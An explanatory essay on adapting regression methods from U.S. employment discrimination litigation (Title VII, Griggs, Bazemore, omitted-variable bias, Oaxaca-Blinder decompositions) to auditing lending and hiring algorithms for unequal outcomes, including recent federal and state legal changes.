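# Regression analysis from employment discrimination cases as a way to audit AI systems for unequal outcomes

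## The legal question and the systems being audited

In employment discrimination cases, economists use regression analysis to compare workers who are alike in the ways that should matter. This statistical method estimates how an outcome such as pay varies with several factors at once. Suppose women at a company earn less than men, even among workers with the same experience in the same kind of job. Experience and job type cannot explain the remaining difference, so a court may take it as evidence that sex does.

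The same comparison is possible when software makes the decision. Lenders, employers and insurers score people with models trained on past data, and these systems leave a record of whom they approved, rejected and charged more. An outcome audit compares the decisions or prices that different groups received from a system in use. The auditor can do this without reading the code. Whether the economists' method works for these systems depends on what a plaintiff has to prove and how much anyone knows about the reasons behind a score.

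### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes add age and disability. A protected group is one defined by any of these traits. The plainest violation is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and the plaintiff must prove that the employer did so intentionally. Disparate treatment can be a single act, such as paying one woman less because she is a woman, or an unwritten practice of doing the same across many pay decisions.

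Disparate impact requires no such proof. It occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks adequate justification, and it entered American law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, had openly confined its Black employees to the labor department, where the best-paid worker earned less than the worst-paid worker in any other department, according to Quimbee's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, a case brief for law students. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for every department except labor. It added a written test on the day Title VII took effect. Both rules applied to everyone but shut out Black workers far more often than white workers.

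In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, the lower courts found no intentional discrimination in the requirements. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously for the workers because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in the opinion, reprinted by Teaching American History, that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation."

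A résumé-scoring model resembles the diploma rule. It applies one formula to every applicant, it usually has no field for race, and its developers may have intended no harm. Most legal argument about discriminatory software therefore relies on disparate impact. A firm that used race as an input to its model, or kept a tool because of whom it excluded, would also face a disparate treatment claim.

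### The three steps of an impact case

In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and set out what each side must prove. The Office of Legal Counsel, whose Justice Department lawyers advise the executive branch, summarizes these requirements in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion critical of such liability. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

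In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite people and the other jobs mostly to white people. The Supreme Court held that such raw figures were not enough, and that plaintiffs first had to isolate the specific practice behind the imbalance. In 1991, Congress overrode a different part of the decision by making the employer prove the justification for a practice, but it kept the requirement to identify a specific one. It also added an exception that lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A score that blends several hundred inputs seems likely to qualify.

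A regression serves a different purpose under each of the two theories. In a treatment case about a pattern of decisions, it provides evidence about intent. The economist identifies the legitimate factors, which are characteristics that the decision-maker is entitled to use even if groups differ on them. These enter the regression as controls, variables that it holds constant to compare people who are alike on them. If a substantial gap between groups remains, deliberate discrimination becomes a more likely explanation. Employers usually reply that the economist left out a relevant factor. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted that statistics, together with workers' accounts, could be enough to require the employer to answer such a case.

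In a disparate impact case, regression is used mainly at the first step, where it helps show that the gap comes from the challenged practice and not from some other difference between the groups. The choice of controls needs more care here. If the challenged practice is a diploma requirement, an economist who compares only applicants with diplomas will miss the gap that the requirement causes. The employer must prove at the next step that a diploma is a good reason to hire someone. A different regression can help with that, by relating the test or score to later job performance (or, for a lender, to default). To evaluate a less discriminatory alternative, the analyst needs to run it and the existing system on the same applicants and measure how much accuracy the alternative loses and how much it shrinks the gap.

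### What a scoring system does

A machine-learned scoring system uses facts about a person as inputs. A lending model might use income, existing debts and late payments, while a hiring model might use years of experience, the wording of a résumé, or answers to a questionnaire. The developer also picks a target, the outcome the model will learn to predict, such as default within two years or a manager's rating after the first year of work.

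In training, a program goes through past cases in which both the inputs and the target are known, and adjusts the weights in a formula until its predictions come close to what happened. The formula can then produce a score for a new applicant, such as a 7 percent chance of default.

The lender or employer still has to turn a score into a decision. A lender may set a cut-off, perhaps rejecting everyone whose estimated risk is above 10 percent, or raise the interest rate as the risk goes up. In hiring, a recruiter may see only the top fifty candidates, or may see everyone's scores and be free to ignore them. This human review complicates an audit because a gap among the people finally hired reflects both the software's scores and the recruiter's choices. An auditor who wants to examine the software therefore needs records of who got through each stage.

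Each of these parts can widen a gap between groups without mentioning the group. ZIP codes can stand in for race. A cut-off can fall where two groups' scores differ most, and moving it will change the approval gap even though the formula stays the same. The target needs particular scrutiny because, if managers rated women unfairly in the past, a model that predicts managers' ratings well will reproduce that unfairness and still be measured as accurate.

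### The missing list of legitimate factors

An ordinary pay policy might set a salary range for each job grade, start new employees at the bottom of the range plus 2 percent for each year of relevant experience, and base annual raises on a performance rating. An economist who examines pay at this company has a fair idea what to control for, because the employer listed the factors in writing. Plaintiffs may object to any of them, arguing for example that the ratings are biased or that the company steers women into the lower grades. Such objections can decide a case, but both sides are arguing about the same list, and the employer can be made to defend any factor on it.

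A lending model with four hundred inputs comes with no such list. The developer kept each input because it improved prediction on past data, and nobody had to explain why a lender should be entitled to hold it against a borrower. Software that ranks inputs by their influence on the score doesn't help much, because it doesn't show whether an input should have influenced the score. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that automated screens can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. She used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

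In an invented example, a lender's model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap is 9 points among applicants with the same income, and 4 points among those with the same income, debts and record of late payments. If the auditor controls for everything the model uses, the gap will be zero or close to it, because the model gives identical scores to people with identical inputs. All four figures are arithmetically correct, so somebody has to decide which one measures discrimination. For the pay policy, the employer's own document gave a first answer, but the lender's model has no such document. This missing specification of legitimate factors is the main difference between auditing a learned model and studying a written policy.

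Employment law offers a partial substitute. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted jointly in 1978, call on employers to validate a selection procedure that has an adverse impact. One way is a criterion-related validity study, which uses data to show that the procedure predicts important elements of work behavior or correlates significantly with them. A learned model seems well suited to this kind of study because it is trained to find correlations with a target. But the study evaluates the score as a whole, so it does not show which of the four hundred inputs are legitimate, and its results are only as reliable as its measure of good work.

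### Federal law in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact, but the language Congress added to Title VII in 1991 remains in force because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The change began with Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). President Trump declared it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to make its enforcement a low priority, as Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025) explains.

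The EEOC then stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, its only Democratic appointee, denounced the accompanying enforcement plan and pointed to the spread of AI tools in employment, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's reading of Title VII was constitutional, and on June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that it was not.

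The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears liability for statistical disparities alone will start hiring to even them out, which is itself race discrimination. Its chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven had violated Title VII by throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates outscored the others. The city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking that using the results would have made it liable. The case may also matter to a company that changes its model because an audit found unequal outcomes.

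The office derives three limits from this. An employer satisfies the second step, business necessity, by showing that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs must tie the disparity to a specific practice from the complaint onward. An alternative counts only if it is equally effective, with cost taken into account. If courts accepted these limits, a learned model would probably pass the second step almost automatically, because training produces some correlation with a plausible target. An audit would then matter mainly for showing that the system caused the gap and that an equally effective system would have caused a smaller one.

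*Griggs* is an awkward precedent for this view because the Court imposed liability despite findings that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent. The office replies that the facts showed at least a serious risk of such intent. It allows that statistics can be evidence of intent in pattern-or-practice cases, so the traditional regression can still be used under its reading. It takes no position on age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute and is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over applicant-screening software.

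Three days after the DOJ issued its opinion, Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advised employers that the opinion lacks the force of law. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick explained that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII and that courts continue to cite the Uniform Guidelines.

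The Guidelines are being rescinded one agency at a time because several agencies keep their own copies. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) withdrew the Labor Department's copy, effective October 26, 2026, and stated that this did not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed them from its own hiring regulations after the June opinion. The EEOC's copy matters most to private employers. The EEOC put rescission on its regulatory agenda, which the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes as a statement of intent. It has since sent a proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Until the EEOC issues a final rule, its copy remains in the regulations, including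 the four-fifths rule, a rough test for flagging low selection rates.

Credit law has changed further. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through Regulation B. Since 1977 that rule had included a statement that Congress intended to apply an "effects test" to credit, as the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. On April 22, 2026, the bureau published a final rule eliminating the test, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under the new text, the act does not recognize an effects test, though the ban on disparate treatment remains, KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* notes. The bureau had already dropped disparate impact from its supervision and enforcement, according to its report to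 Congress, cited in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Judges in private suits need not accept the bureau's reading, because since *Loper Bright* (2024) courts interpret statutes for themselves.

The credit rule matters most for credit cards, personal loans and most auto loans. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to remove its regulation on these claims, but it cannot abolish the claims themselves because the Supreme Court recognized them in *Inclusive Communities* (2015).

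### State law

As federal agencies withdraw, much of the legal reason to audit outcomes now comes from the states. Since January 2026, an employer in Illinois commits a civil rights violation if its use of AI in hiring, promotion or firing has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, and they treat an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, as relevant evidence in a lawsuit. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover housing, lending and jobs. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names New Jersey, California and Massachusetts as states where banks still face strict anti-discrimination rules.

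Connecticut amended its privacy act in 2025 to require impact assessments from companies that profile consumers for consequential decisions. Colorado passed a broad act on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and replaced it in 2026. The state's ordinary civil rights statutes apply to automated decisions regardless. New York City requires bias audits of certain hiring tools. It is uncertain how long these laws will stand. The president also told the attorney general in Executive Order 14281 to determine whether federal authority preempts state laws on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

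## How a discrimination regression works

An expert who testifies about pay discrimination usually starts from one equation, fitted to the employer's payroll records. In its simplest form it looks like this:

pay = a + b × woman + c × experience + error

Each employee is one row of data. "Woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, pay is the annual salary, and experience is in years. The error is the part of a salary that the other terms don't account for. Software finds the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared errors, a method called least squares.

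The number a is then the predicted salary of a man with no experience, and c is the amount each additional year of experience adds. The lawyers care about b, the average difference in pay between women and men with the same experience. If b is −2,000, the women earn $2,000 less on average. A real analysis has more controls, such as education or job type, each with its own coefficient (the number that multiplies it). Then b is the average difference in pay between women and men who are alike on all the controls.

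The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), a chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for federal judges, gives a three-step procedure that shows what "holding experience constant" means and produces exactly the same b. The first step is to predict everyone's pay from experience alone and record how far each person's actual pay is above or below the prediction. The second step is to do the same for the woman variable. The third is to fit a line that predicts the first set of differences from the second, and the slope of that line is b. If every man at a firm had a certain kind of experience and no woman did, the second step would leave no differences, and no regression could separate the effect of sex from the effect of experience.

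### What a missing factor does to the result

Suppose the men at a company average 10 years of experience and the women average 6. Men start at $30,000, each year of experience adds $1,000, and a woman earns $2,000 less than a man with equal experience. The average man then earns $40,000, and the average woman earns $30,000 − $2,000 + $6,000 = $34,000.

The raw gap is therefore $6,000, and the gap after controlling for experience is $2,000. An expert who leaves experience out will report the full $6,000, of which $1,000 × 4 = $4,000 really comes from the difference in experience. That $4,000 is omitted-variable bias, the error in an estimated gap that arises when the regression leaves out a relevant legitimate factor. The general formula is:

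estimated b = true b + c × d

Here c is the effect of the missing factor on pay, and d is the difference in that factor between the groups. In the example, women have four fewer years than men, so d is −4 and the estimate is −2,000 + 1,000 × (−4) = −6,000. If the regression already has other controls, d is the difference between women and men who are alike on those controls. If several factors are missing, each adds its own c × d term.

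A missing factor distorts b only if c and d are both nonzero. A manager may testify truthfully that punctuality affects raises, but leaving punctuality out does not bias the estimated gap if the women are as punctual as the men. The bias can also hide discrimination. The National Academies describe an expert who has no data on skill but knows that the women are, on average, more skillful than the men. The gap this expert finds is probably too small.

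The guide also uses the real salaries of 1,715 New York Times employees. The newspaper relied on these data in its defense against a sex-discrimination suit that settled in 1978. Men earned $10,979 more than women on average. Controlling for experience reduced the difference to $1,675, so experience accounted for about 85 percent of the raw gap. Whether the rest reflected discrimination depends on which other variables the regression should have included.

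### Yes-or-no decisions

Hiring and loan approval have only two outcomes. An ordinary regression can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1 for such decisions, so experts often use logistic regression instead:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × group + c × controls

In this equation, p is the probability of a favorable decision, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power b gives the odds ratio, which is the group's odds divided by the odds of otherwise similar people outside the group.

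The lender in the earlier example approved 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. The odds of approval are 60/40, or 1.5, for white applicants and 45/55, or 0.82, for Black applicants, so the odds ratio before any controls is 0.55. Black applicants are 75 percent as likely as white applicants to be approved, since 45/60 is 0.75. This figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. People often misread the odds ratio as an impact ratio, which here would mean concluding that Black applicants are 55 percent as likely to get a loan.

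The same odds ratio can also correspond to very different gaps in approval rates. With an odds ratio of 0.55, a group's approval rate is 35 percent if the rate for similar people outside it is 50 percent, 83 percent if their rate is 90 percent, and about 3 percent if their rate is 5 percent. The National Academies suggest calculating the change in probability for each person in the data and averaging these changes, which gives a result in percentage points that a judge can understand.

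Another reason to prefer the average gap in percentage points is that an odds ratio can change when an expert adds a control unrelated to race. For example, suppose a lender has two equally large pools of applicants, one strong and one weak, with each racial group split evenly between them. The lender approves 90 percent of white and 82 percent of Black applicants in the strong pool, and 10 and 5 percent in the weak one. The odds ratio is about 0.5 in each pool but 0.77 when the pools are combined, even though neither group has a larger share of strong applicants. The simple omitted-variable formula therefore does not apply to odds ratios. The average gap is about 6.5 percentage points whether or not the pools are combined.

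### *Bazemore* and the incomplete regression

No expert can control for everything that affects pay, so courts have had to decide how incomplete a regression can be. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). Until 1965 the North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service had separate branches for white and Black staff and paid the Black staff less. It then merged the branches, but some of the pay disparity remained when Title VII began to cover public employers in 1972.

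An official of the service testified that education, tenure, job title and job performance determined salaries. The federal government had joined the suit on the workers' side, and its expert controlled for the first three factors. Black employees earned $331 a year less than comparable white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975.

The appeals court called this analysis unacceptable as evidence because it did not include every measurable variable that might affect salary. The court was especially concerned about pay increases that differed from county to county. All nine justices disagreed, and Justice William Brennan wrote that a missing variable will normally affect an analysis's "probativeness, not its admissibility," so a court should consider the regression and decide how much it proves. The plaintiffs had to show only that discrimination was more likely than not, and a regression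 that covers the major factors can help show that. In a footnote, Brennan added that some regressions may be too incomplete to admit.

His answer on the county raises follows the logic of the omitted-variable formula. Counties contributed different amounts to salaries, so c was not zero. But the government had evidence that Black employees were not concentrated in the low-paying counties, so d was near zero and the county differences could not explain a racial gap.

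The missing performance variable did not help the employer's case either. Its own expert, using much the same model, found a gap of $384 for 1975, which rose to $475 when he added performance rankings. The increase undercuts the claim that performance accounted for the gap. It is only weak evidence that leaving out performance had hidden discrimination, because a fifth of the data was missing once the rankings were added and the expert could not explain the increase. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that the defendants had simply declared that many factors go into a salary, without trying to show that the gap disappears when those factors are accounted for.

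Lower courts still disagree about when a regression omits too much to be used as evidence. In *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University* (1996), a federal appeals court considered a salary regression that left out performance measures. According to the National Academies, the judges split three ways. Some thought the omission raised a factual question for trial, one thought it could make the study inadmissible, and another thought the expert had been right to leave the measures out. In 2017, a federal court in Virginia excluded an expert's report that did not control for specific job classification.

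### What a critic has to show

After *Bazemore*, several courts put the burden on the party challenging a regression. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), the Second Circuit required the employer to show that each factor it wanted to add was relevant and that adding the factors would weaken the evidence of a pay gap. In *Allen v. Seidman* (1989), the Seventh Circuit was similarly skeptical of a defendant who complained about a missing variable but had not run the regression with it.

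*Title VII, Multiple Linear Regression Models, and the Courts* (1983), a law journal note, sets out three conditions for an employer to object successfully that a regression omits a relevant factor. If the omitted factor is supervisory ability, for example, women at the firm must have less of it than men. The measure of it must not be a tainted variable, one that may itself result from discrimination, such as a biased supervisor's rating. And adding it to the regression must eliminate the gap between men and women or make it statistically insignificant. In a Pennsylvania case against an operating engineers' union, the defendants' objection failed the last condition. The plaintiffs found that minority members got 109 fewer hours of work a year than other members. The defendants said the analysis ignored skills and willingness to travel, but when they added those and other factors, the gap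 was still 79 hours.

Courts sometimes discount a regression for omitting a variable without requiring evidence that the variable matters. In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1986), the EEOC used logistic regression to show that women were less likely to get well-paid commission sales jobs, controlling for the job applied for, age, education and three kinds of experience. The trial court gave the results less weight because they omitted qualities such as assertiveness, friendliness and economic motivation, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed in 1988. Hersch and Bullock (2014), in *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases*, object that Sears never had to prove that these qualities differed by sex or that they mattered statistically in hiring. The court also named interest in commission sales, which is a more serious omission. If fewer of the female applicants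 wanted that work, the regression would exaggerate the gap, but somebody needed to measure that difference in interest.

Hersch and Bullock also studied 78 published Title VII cases. Presenting a regression did not substantially raise the plaintiff's chance of winning, and plaintiffs were much less likely to win when the court recognized one of three common criticisms: missing variables, a small sample or a lack of statistical significance. Hersch and Bullock consider most of these criticisms invalid and want court-appointed economists to review the evidence first. They describe a 1986 proceeding in which an administrative law judge, tired of hearing about missing variables, mocked experts who are paid to point them out. Their results don't show how often the courts were wrong, because a poor regression is both easier to criticize and more likely to lose.

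The sample-size objection is that with few employees, a handful of unusual salaries can move b a long way in either direction. Irrelevant controls make b even less precise. Courts often look for a gap of about two standard deviations before they rule out chance. In *Lavin-McEleney v. Marist College* (2001), a professor who alleged unequal pay won after her expert analyzed salaries from the entire faculty to get enough data. But pooling more people has legal limits. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that region-wide regressions could not establish a disparity common to every store. A lender's software may make thousands of decisions a week, so an auditor will seldom have too few cases overall, but may have few for a small group.

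Other disputes concern functional form, meaning the mathematical shape of the equation. In the simple pay equation, the twentieth year of experience adds as much to a salary as the first. In the New York Times data, the first year added $2,287 and the third only $2,143, so the analysis included the square of experience to allow the value of each additional year to change. An expert can also multiply sex by experience, which allows the pay gap between men and women to grow or shrink with experience.

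These choices can reverse a result. In *Presseisen v. Swarthmore College* (1977), female professors presented regressions in which women earned less than men. The college answered that salaries rose faster in some male-dominated divisions, perhaps because physicists were scarcer than English professors. Its own regression, which accounted for this, showed no correlation between sex and salary, and the court accepted the criticism. But the 1983 note points out that the college had apparently also controlled for whether each professor started in a junior or senior post, which would have hidden any discrimination in those first appointments. In the case against the engineers' union, by contrast, the plaintiffs' expert had already tried a nonlinear model and got similar results, and the judge did not take the objection seriously.

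### Whether b measures a cause

Title VII forbids an employer to pay someone less because of sex, so the legal question is about cause. The coefficient b is a difference between averages. It measures the effect of sex on pay only if the equation has the right form, omits no factor related to both sex and pay, and includes no control that results from the discrimination at issue.

In *Causal Inference in Civil Rights Litigation*, Greiner (2008) argued that experts estimate b without first defining the causal effect they want to measure, and proposed using the potential outcomes framework to define it. For a woman at the firm, the effect is the difference between her actual salary and the salary she would have received if the employer had perceived her as a man. Nobody can observe the second salary, so the analyst estimates it from the salaries of men who resemble her in the relevant respects.

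An old objection to estimating the effects of race and sex is that researchers cannot randomly assign them, and that nearly everything an employer might measure comes after birth and so could be a consequence of them. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, replied that researchers can study the effect of the perceived trait instead. An experimenter can change the name on a résumé, and an employer first perceives an applicant at a particular time, long after birth.

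That timing also helps the analyst choose controls. The analyst should control for facts settled before the employer first perceived a person's sex, such as years of schooling. A supervisor's rating comes later and may depend on sex, so controlling for it can hide part of the effect. Greiner (2010), in *Not All Statistics Are Created Equal*, compares this to controlling for lung cancer in a study of whether smoking kills. That control would remove many of the deaths smoking causes from the estimate and make smoking look safer than it is.

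Greiner also objects that a single coefficient, b, implies that being a woman lowers a senior manager's pay by as much as a file clerk's, which is unlikely. Greiner's other objection is that an expert who sees the pay results while choosing the equation can keep adjusting it until it favors the client. Greiner proposes that the expert first find comparable groups of men and women without access to the salary data. Steven Willborn and Ramona Paetzold answered that the usual checks on regression and cross-examination by the other side are enough, and that it is hard to tell which variables come before the employer's perception. The proposal to hide the salaries seems worth adopting whichever side is right about the rest, since it removes one opportunity to choose an equation for its result. It doesn't solve the problem of missing factors, because two groups can match perfectly on everything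 in the personnel files and still differ in something nobody recorded.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) raise a deeper objection in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They argue that people often don't perceive race separately from the other features that affect a decision. If an interviewer's impression that a candidate is "confident" already depends on the candidate's race, there is no race-free impression of confidence to hold constant. They conclude that studies of discrimination must first define what just treatment would be, given the social differences that make up race. The argument is strong for interviews and police stops. It is weaker for a pay study that controls only for years of service and type of degree, although someone still has to decide that those are fair reasons to pay people differently.

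Greiner's approach applies to fewer cases than b does. In a 2006 blog post, *Causation and Manipulation, V*, he wrote that it works where an analyst can identify a specific decision-maker, but that it cannot estimate the effect of gender on salaries nationwide. The comparison is hard to define for a résumé-scoring model with no field for race, because there is no obvious moment at which the model perceives an applicant's race. Greiner also developed the approach for intentional discrimination, whereas a disparate impact plaintiff must prove a different causal claim, that using the model produced the gap.

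### The employer's list of factors

In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York* (1989), the Second Circuit said the expert's first task is to specify all the possible legitimate factors likely to affect the decision significantly. If no written pay policy sets them out, testimony can supply a first version of the list, as one official's did in *Bazemore*. The employer could then hardly call the regression arbitrary for using factors its own official had named.

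The method assumes that someone can explain which factors went into a decision, and that the expert can measure them and test whether they account for the gap. This is a reasonable assumption about a human employer. Even in *Sears*, where the company relied on qualities that were hard to measure, lawyers could ask the managers who did the hiring what they looked for and why.

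## Splitting a group gap into explained and unexplained parts

A regression with one coefficient for experience assumes that another year of experience raises a woman's pay by as much as a man's. The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition drops this assumption. The analyst fits one regression to the men and another to the women, then splits the difference in average pay into a part explained by differences in the controls and a remaining, unexplained gap. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published the idea for comparing population rates in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately applied it to wages in 1973.

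### Deriving the split

With experience as the only control, the two regressions are:

men's pay = aM + cM × experience + error

women's pay = aW + cW × experience + error

A least-squares line always passes through the averages of the data it is fitted to. Men's average pay is therefore aM + cM × XM, where XM is their average experience, and women's is aW + cW × XW. The gap is men's average pay minus women's.

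The next step brings in a number that nobody can observe, namely what the women would earn on average if the employer applied the men's equation to them. That number is aM + cM × XW. Subtracting it from the gap and adding it back changes nothing, but the terms can then be regrouped:

gap = cM × (XM − XW) + [(aM − aW) + (cM − cW) × XW]

The first term is the explained part, the difference in experience valued at the men's rate. The bracket is the unexplained part, the distance between the two pay equations at the women's average experience. Each additional control adds a term to each part.

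Suppose men at a firm start at $50,000, gain $1,000 for each year of experience and average 10 years. Women also start at $50,000, but they gain $500 for each year and average 6 years. The men average $60,000 and the women $53,000, so the gap is $7,000. Under the men's equation, the women would average $56,000. The difference in experience therefore explains $4,000 of the gap and leaves $3,000 unexplained.

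The analyst could just as well have calculated what the men would earn under the women's equation, which is $55,000. Experience then explains only $2,000 of the gap and leaves $5,000 unexplained. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the men's four extra years are worth $4,000 at the men's rate and $2,000 at the women's. If a year of experience paid the same to everyone, the two calculations would agree, and the unexplained gap would equal the coefficient b from a single regression, apart from its sign.

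### Which group's equation to use

The reference group is the group whose equation the analyst applies to everyone. With men as the reference, the unexplained gap is how much less the average woman earns than a man with her experience would, which seems the natural figure for back pay. With women as the reference, it is how much more the average man earns than a woman with his experience would. In this firm the second figure is larger because the average man has worked there longer and the gap between the men's and women's pay lines widens with experience.

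David Neumark, an economist, argued in 1988 that each choice implies a theory of what the employer is doing. Using the men's equation treats men's pay as the fair wage and the gap as pure discrimination against women. Using the women's equation treats the gap as pure favoritism toward men. Since employers may do some of each, economists have proposed several compromises, and Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, show that the main ones are all mixtures of the two equations. Reimers weighted them equally. Cotton weighted them by each group's share of the workforce. If 80 percent of the workers in the example are men, the possible answers are:

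| Pay equation applied to everyone | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Women's | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Equal mix | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Mix by workforce share | $3,600 | $3,400 |

Neumark's own proposal lets the mix vary with the type of worker, so that in a job where nine workers in ten are men, the fair wage is close to the men's wage. In practice the analyst fits one regression to everybody and leaves sex out of it. This has a drawback that matters for anyone auditing a system with hundreds of inputs. Flachaire and Picard work out that if the true gap is the same for everyone, Neumark's method reports

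unexplained gap = true gap × (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the controls can predict. They give the example of hair length, which predicts sex well and has nothing to do with pay. Adding it leaves the true gap under the men's or women's equation as it was, but it pushes Neumark's figure toward zero. With a true gap of $3,000 and an R² of 0.6, the method would report $1,200. They recommend publishing R² next to the result so that readers can spot the problem.

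The single coefficient b isn't neutral either. When the gap differs between kinds of worker, b gives the most weight to kinds with many men and many women. Flachaire and Picard construct a case with four kinds of worker in which the two standard decompositions give unexplained gaps of 0.21 and 0.13. The corresponding regression coefficient would be 0.81.

### When the choice reverses the conclusion

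The reference group can even determine which sex appears to be underpaid. Suppose the firm starts women at $54,000 instead of $50,000 and still adds $500 a year. Women now average $57,000. They would average $56,000 under the men's equation, so an expert who uses it would testify that women earn $1,000 more than comparable men. Men average $60,000 but would average $59,000 under the women's equation, so an expert who uses that equation would testify that men earn $1,000 more than comparable women.

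The two pay lines cross at eight years, between the women's average of six and the men's average of ten. Women earn more than men with the same number of years before that point and less after it. An expert who finds this should tell the court, because no single figure describes the pay gap.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in real data. They first compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care, using 3,429 patients and controls such as age, heart rate and temperature, and repeated the comparison in 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of the explained or the unexplained part in 27 subsets. Reversals were more common with more flexible models, occurring in 62 subsets with a small neural network and 76 with TabPFN, a larger network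 pretrained to make predictions from tables of data.

In a subset of 816 patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. The men's condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap when women were the reference group, but −0.7 points when men were. The negative figure means that the men's condition should have made them slightly less likely to die, though a figure that small could be chance.

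The counts probably overstate the danger. A hundred of the 139 subsets were random samples of the same patients, so they are far from independent, and many of the reversals were between two figures close to zero. At least one of the two opposing figures was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only two of the 27 linear reversals, compared with 19 of the 76 for TabPFN.

The results for income are more relevant to a discrimination case. Quintero and colleagues took census data on 871,849 full-time workers and compared incomes by race, sex and place of birth within single states and industries. Linear regression produced reversals in 35 of 217 comparisons, 11 of which involved a statistically significant figure. Collecting more data won't necessarily help, since the example of the crossing pay lines has no sampling error. Quintero and colleagues advise reporting the results for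 both reference groups every time. This seems right, and it takes little extra work. Averaging the two results would hide the disagreement between them, which a reader most needs to know about.

### Dividing the gap among single factors

Lawyers usually want to know more than how much of the gap the controls explain in total. Plaintiffs who object to one control, such as job grade, need to know how much of the gap that control explains, which is harder to work out than it looks.

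How the unexplained part is divided depends on an arbitrary choice of starting point. Suppose a firm has two departments. Men earn $50,000 in accounts and $60,000 in sales. Women earn $48,000 in accounts and $54,000 in sales, and half of them work in each department. With the men's equation as the reference, the unexplained gap is the average of the $2,000 and $6,000 pay differences, or $4,000.

A regression uses one department as its base category and compares the other to it. If the base is accounts, the starting salaries differ by $2,000. The extra pay for working in sales is $10,000 for men and $6,000 for women, and since half the women are in sales, this difference contributes another $2,000. The expert would conclude that unequal rewards for department account for half of the unexplained gap. If the base is sales, the starting salaries differ by $6,000 and department contributes −$2,000,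 so the rewards for department now seem to favor women. The total unexplained gap is $4,000 either way. The breakdown changes only because the analyst chose a different base category, so a court should be suspicious of any testimony that breaks the unexplained gap down by factor.

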